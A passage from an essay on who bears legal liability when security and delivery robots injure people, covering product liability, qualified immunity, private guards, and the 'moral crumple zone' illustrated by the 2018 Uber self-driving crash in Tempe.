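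In many American product liability claims against a manufacturer, the victim has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Lawyers often plead both defect and carelessness. A parking attendant at Arizona State University did so in 2026, alleging that a Starship delivery robot had backed into her and knocked her down, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026).

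A robot that keeps driving over a child's foot looks defective. A detector that mistakes one phone in a thousand for a knife is harder to call defective, because the manufacturer will reply that no detector is perfect and that it sold the robot with a human check. In many states the victim would then have to show that a safer design was practical, such as one in which approval to use force lapses when the target stops running.

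It may also be unclear whether the company that wrote the detector is liable, because American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The EU's new product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose evidence as ordered, and a similar rule would have helped Teng if she had sued.

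When a reporter asked whether the K5s would return to the shopping centre, Stephens replied, "We're not responsible for the patrols there." The answer was reasonable, but a victim may hear something similar from every company involved. Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, favours balancing responsibility between manufacturers, operators and regulators. Making the robot's owner pay first would spare the victim such denials, and the owner could then recover the money from whoever caused the fault.

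Knightscope's move into guard services could also make it easier to decide who is responsible. 404 Media reported that the company bought a security guard firm in 2026 and plans to combine guards with its robots. If Knightscope supplies the robot, the software and the operator, it can't blame another company for any of them. It has also lost money since it started in 2013, so a hotel should check that Knightscope has enough insurance.

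### Police officers and private guards

American police officers have qualified immunity, which private guards usually lack. An officer sued for violating someone's constitutional rights doesn't have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established", which often requires an earlier court decision condemning very similar conduct. Hardly any decisions involve robots, so the first people wrongly injured by police robots may find it especially hard to win. Cities don't have this immunity, but a victim who sues one for a constitutional violation has to show that its policy or custom caused the harm.

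Bystanders may also be unable to rely on the constitutional rule against excessive force. The rule applies when police "seize" someone, and many federal courts hold that police haven't seized a person they hit by accident. If a police robot sprayed the man with the phone, he could rely on the rule because the operator meant to spray him. The mother of the baby in the pram probably couldn't. She would have to bring a constitutional claim that is much harder to win, or sue under state law, where other immunities may apply.

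A private guard who sprays the wrong person faces an ordinary claim for battery or negligence. This makes private companies easier to sue than the police, and gives their insurers a reason to ask how well operators review alarms. But the guard can defend herself by showing that she reasonably believed her client was in danger, even if she was wrong. Private companies also rarely have to publish anything, so the victim starts with less information than someone suing the police.

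### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This person, usually the nearest human operator, protects the system and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash.

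A crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

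Vasquez bore some of the blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive.

The operator of a guard robot could easily end up in the same position. If a company knows that its operators approve 5% of false alarms, it knows before an operator starts work roughly how many wrongful sprayings to expect. After each one, it can still name the operator who pressed the button and perhaps dismiss her.

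Even bystanders can be blamed. After the collision in Palo Alto, one reader asked on the Mountain View Voice's forum why the child was "allowed to be running around".

The obvious reply to Elish is that the whole purpose of requiring human approval is to name a decision-maker. Without one, the companies involved can blame each other. Someone who knows she will have to explain her decision may also look more carefully before making it.

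Holding the operator responsible for approving force is reasonable if she could have decided otherwise. San Francisco's abandoned policy would have put responsibility on a deputy chief, who could ask questions, refuse and demand a better plan. An operator with one blurry picture and three seconds to decide can do little more than guess. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for ignoring what she could see, and to name a manager who is responsible for the detector's threshold, the time limit and the number of robots she watches.
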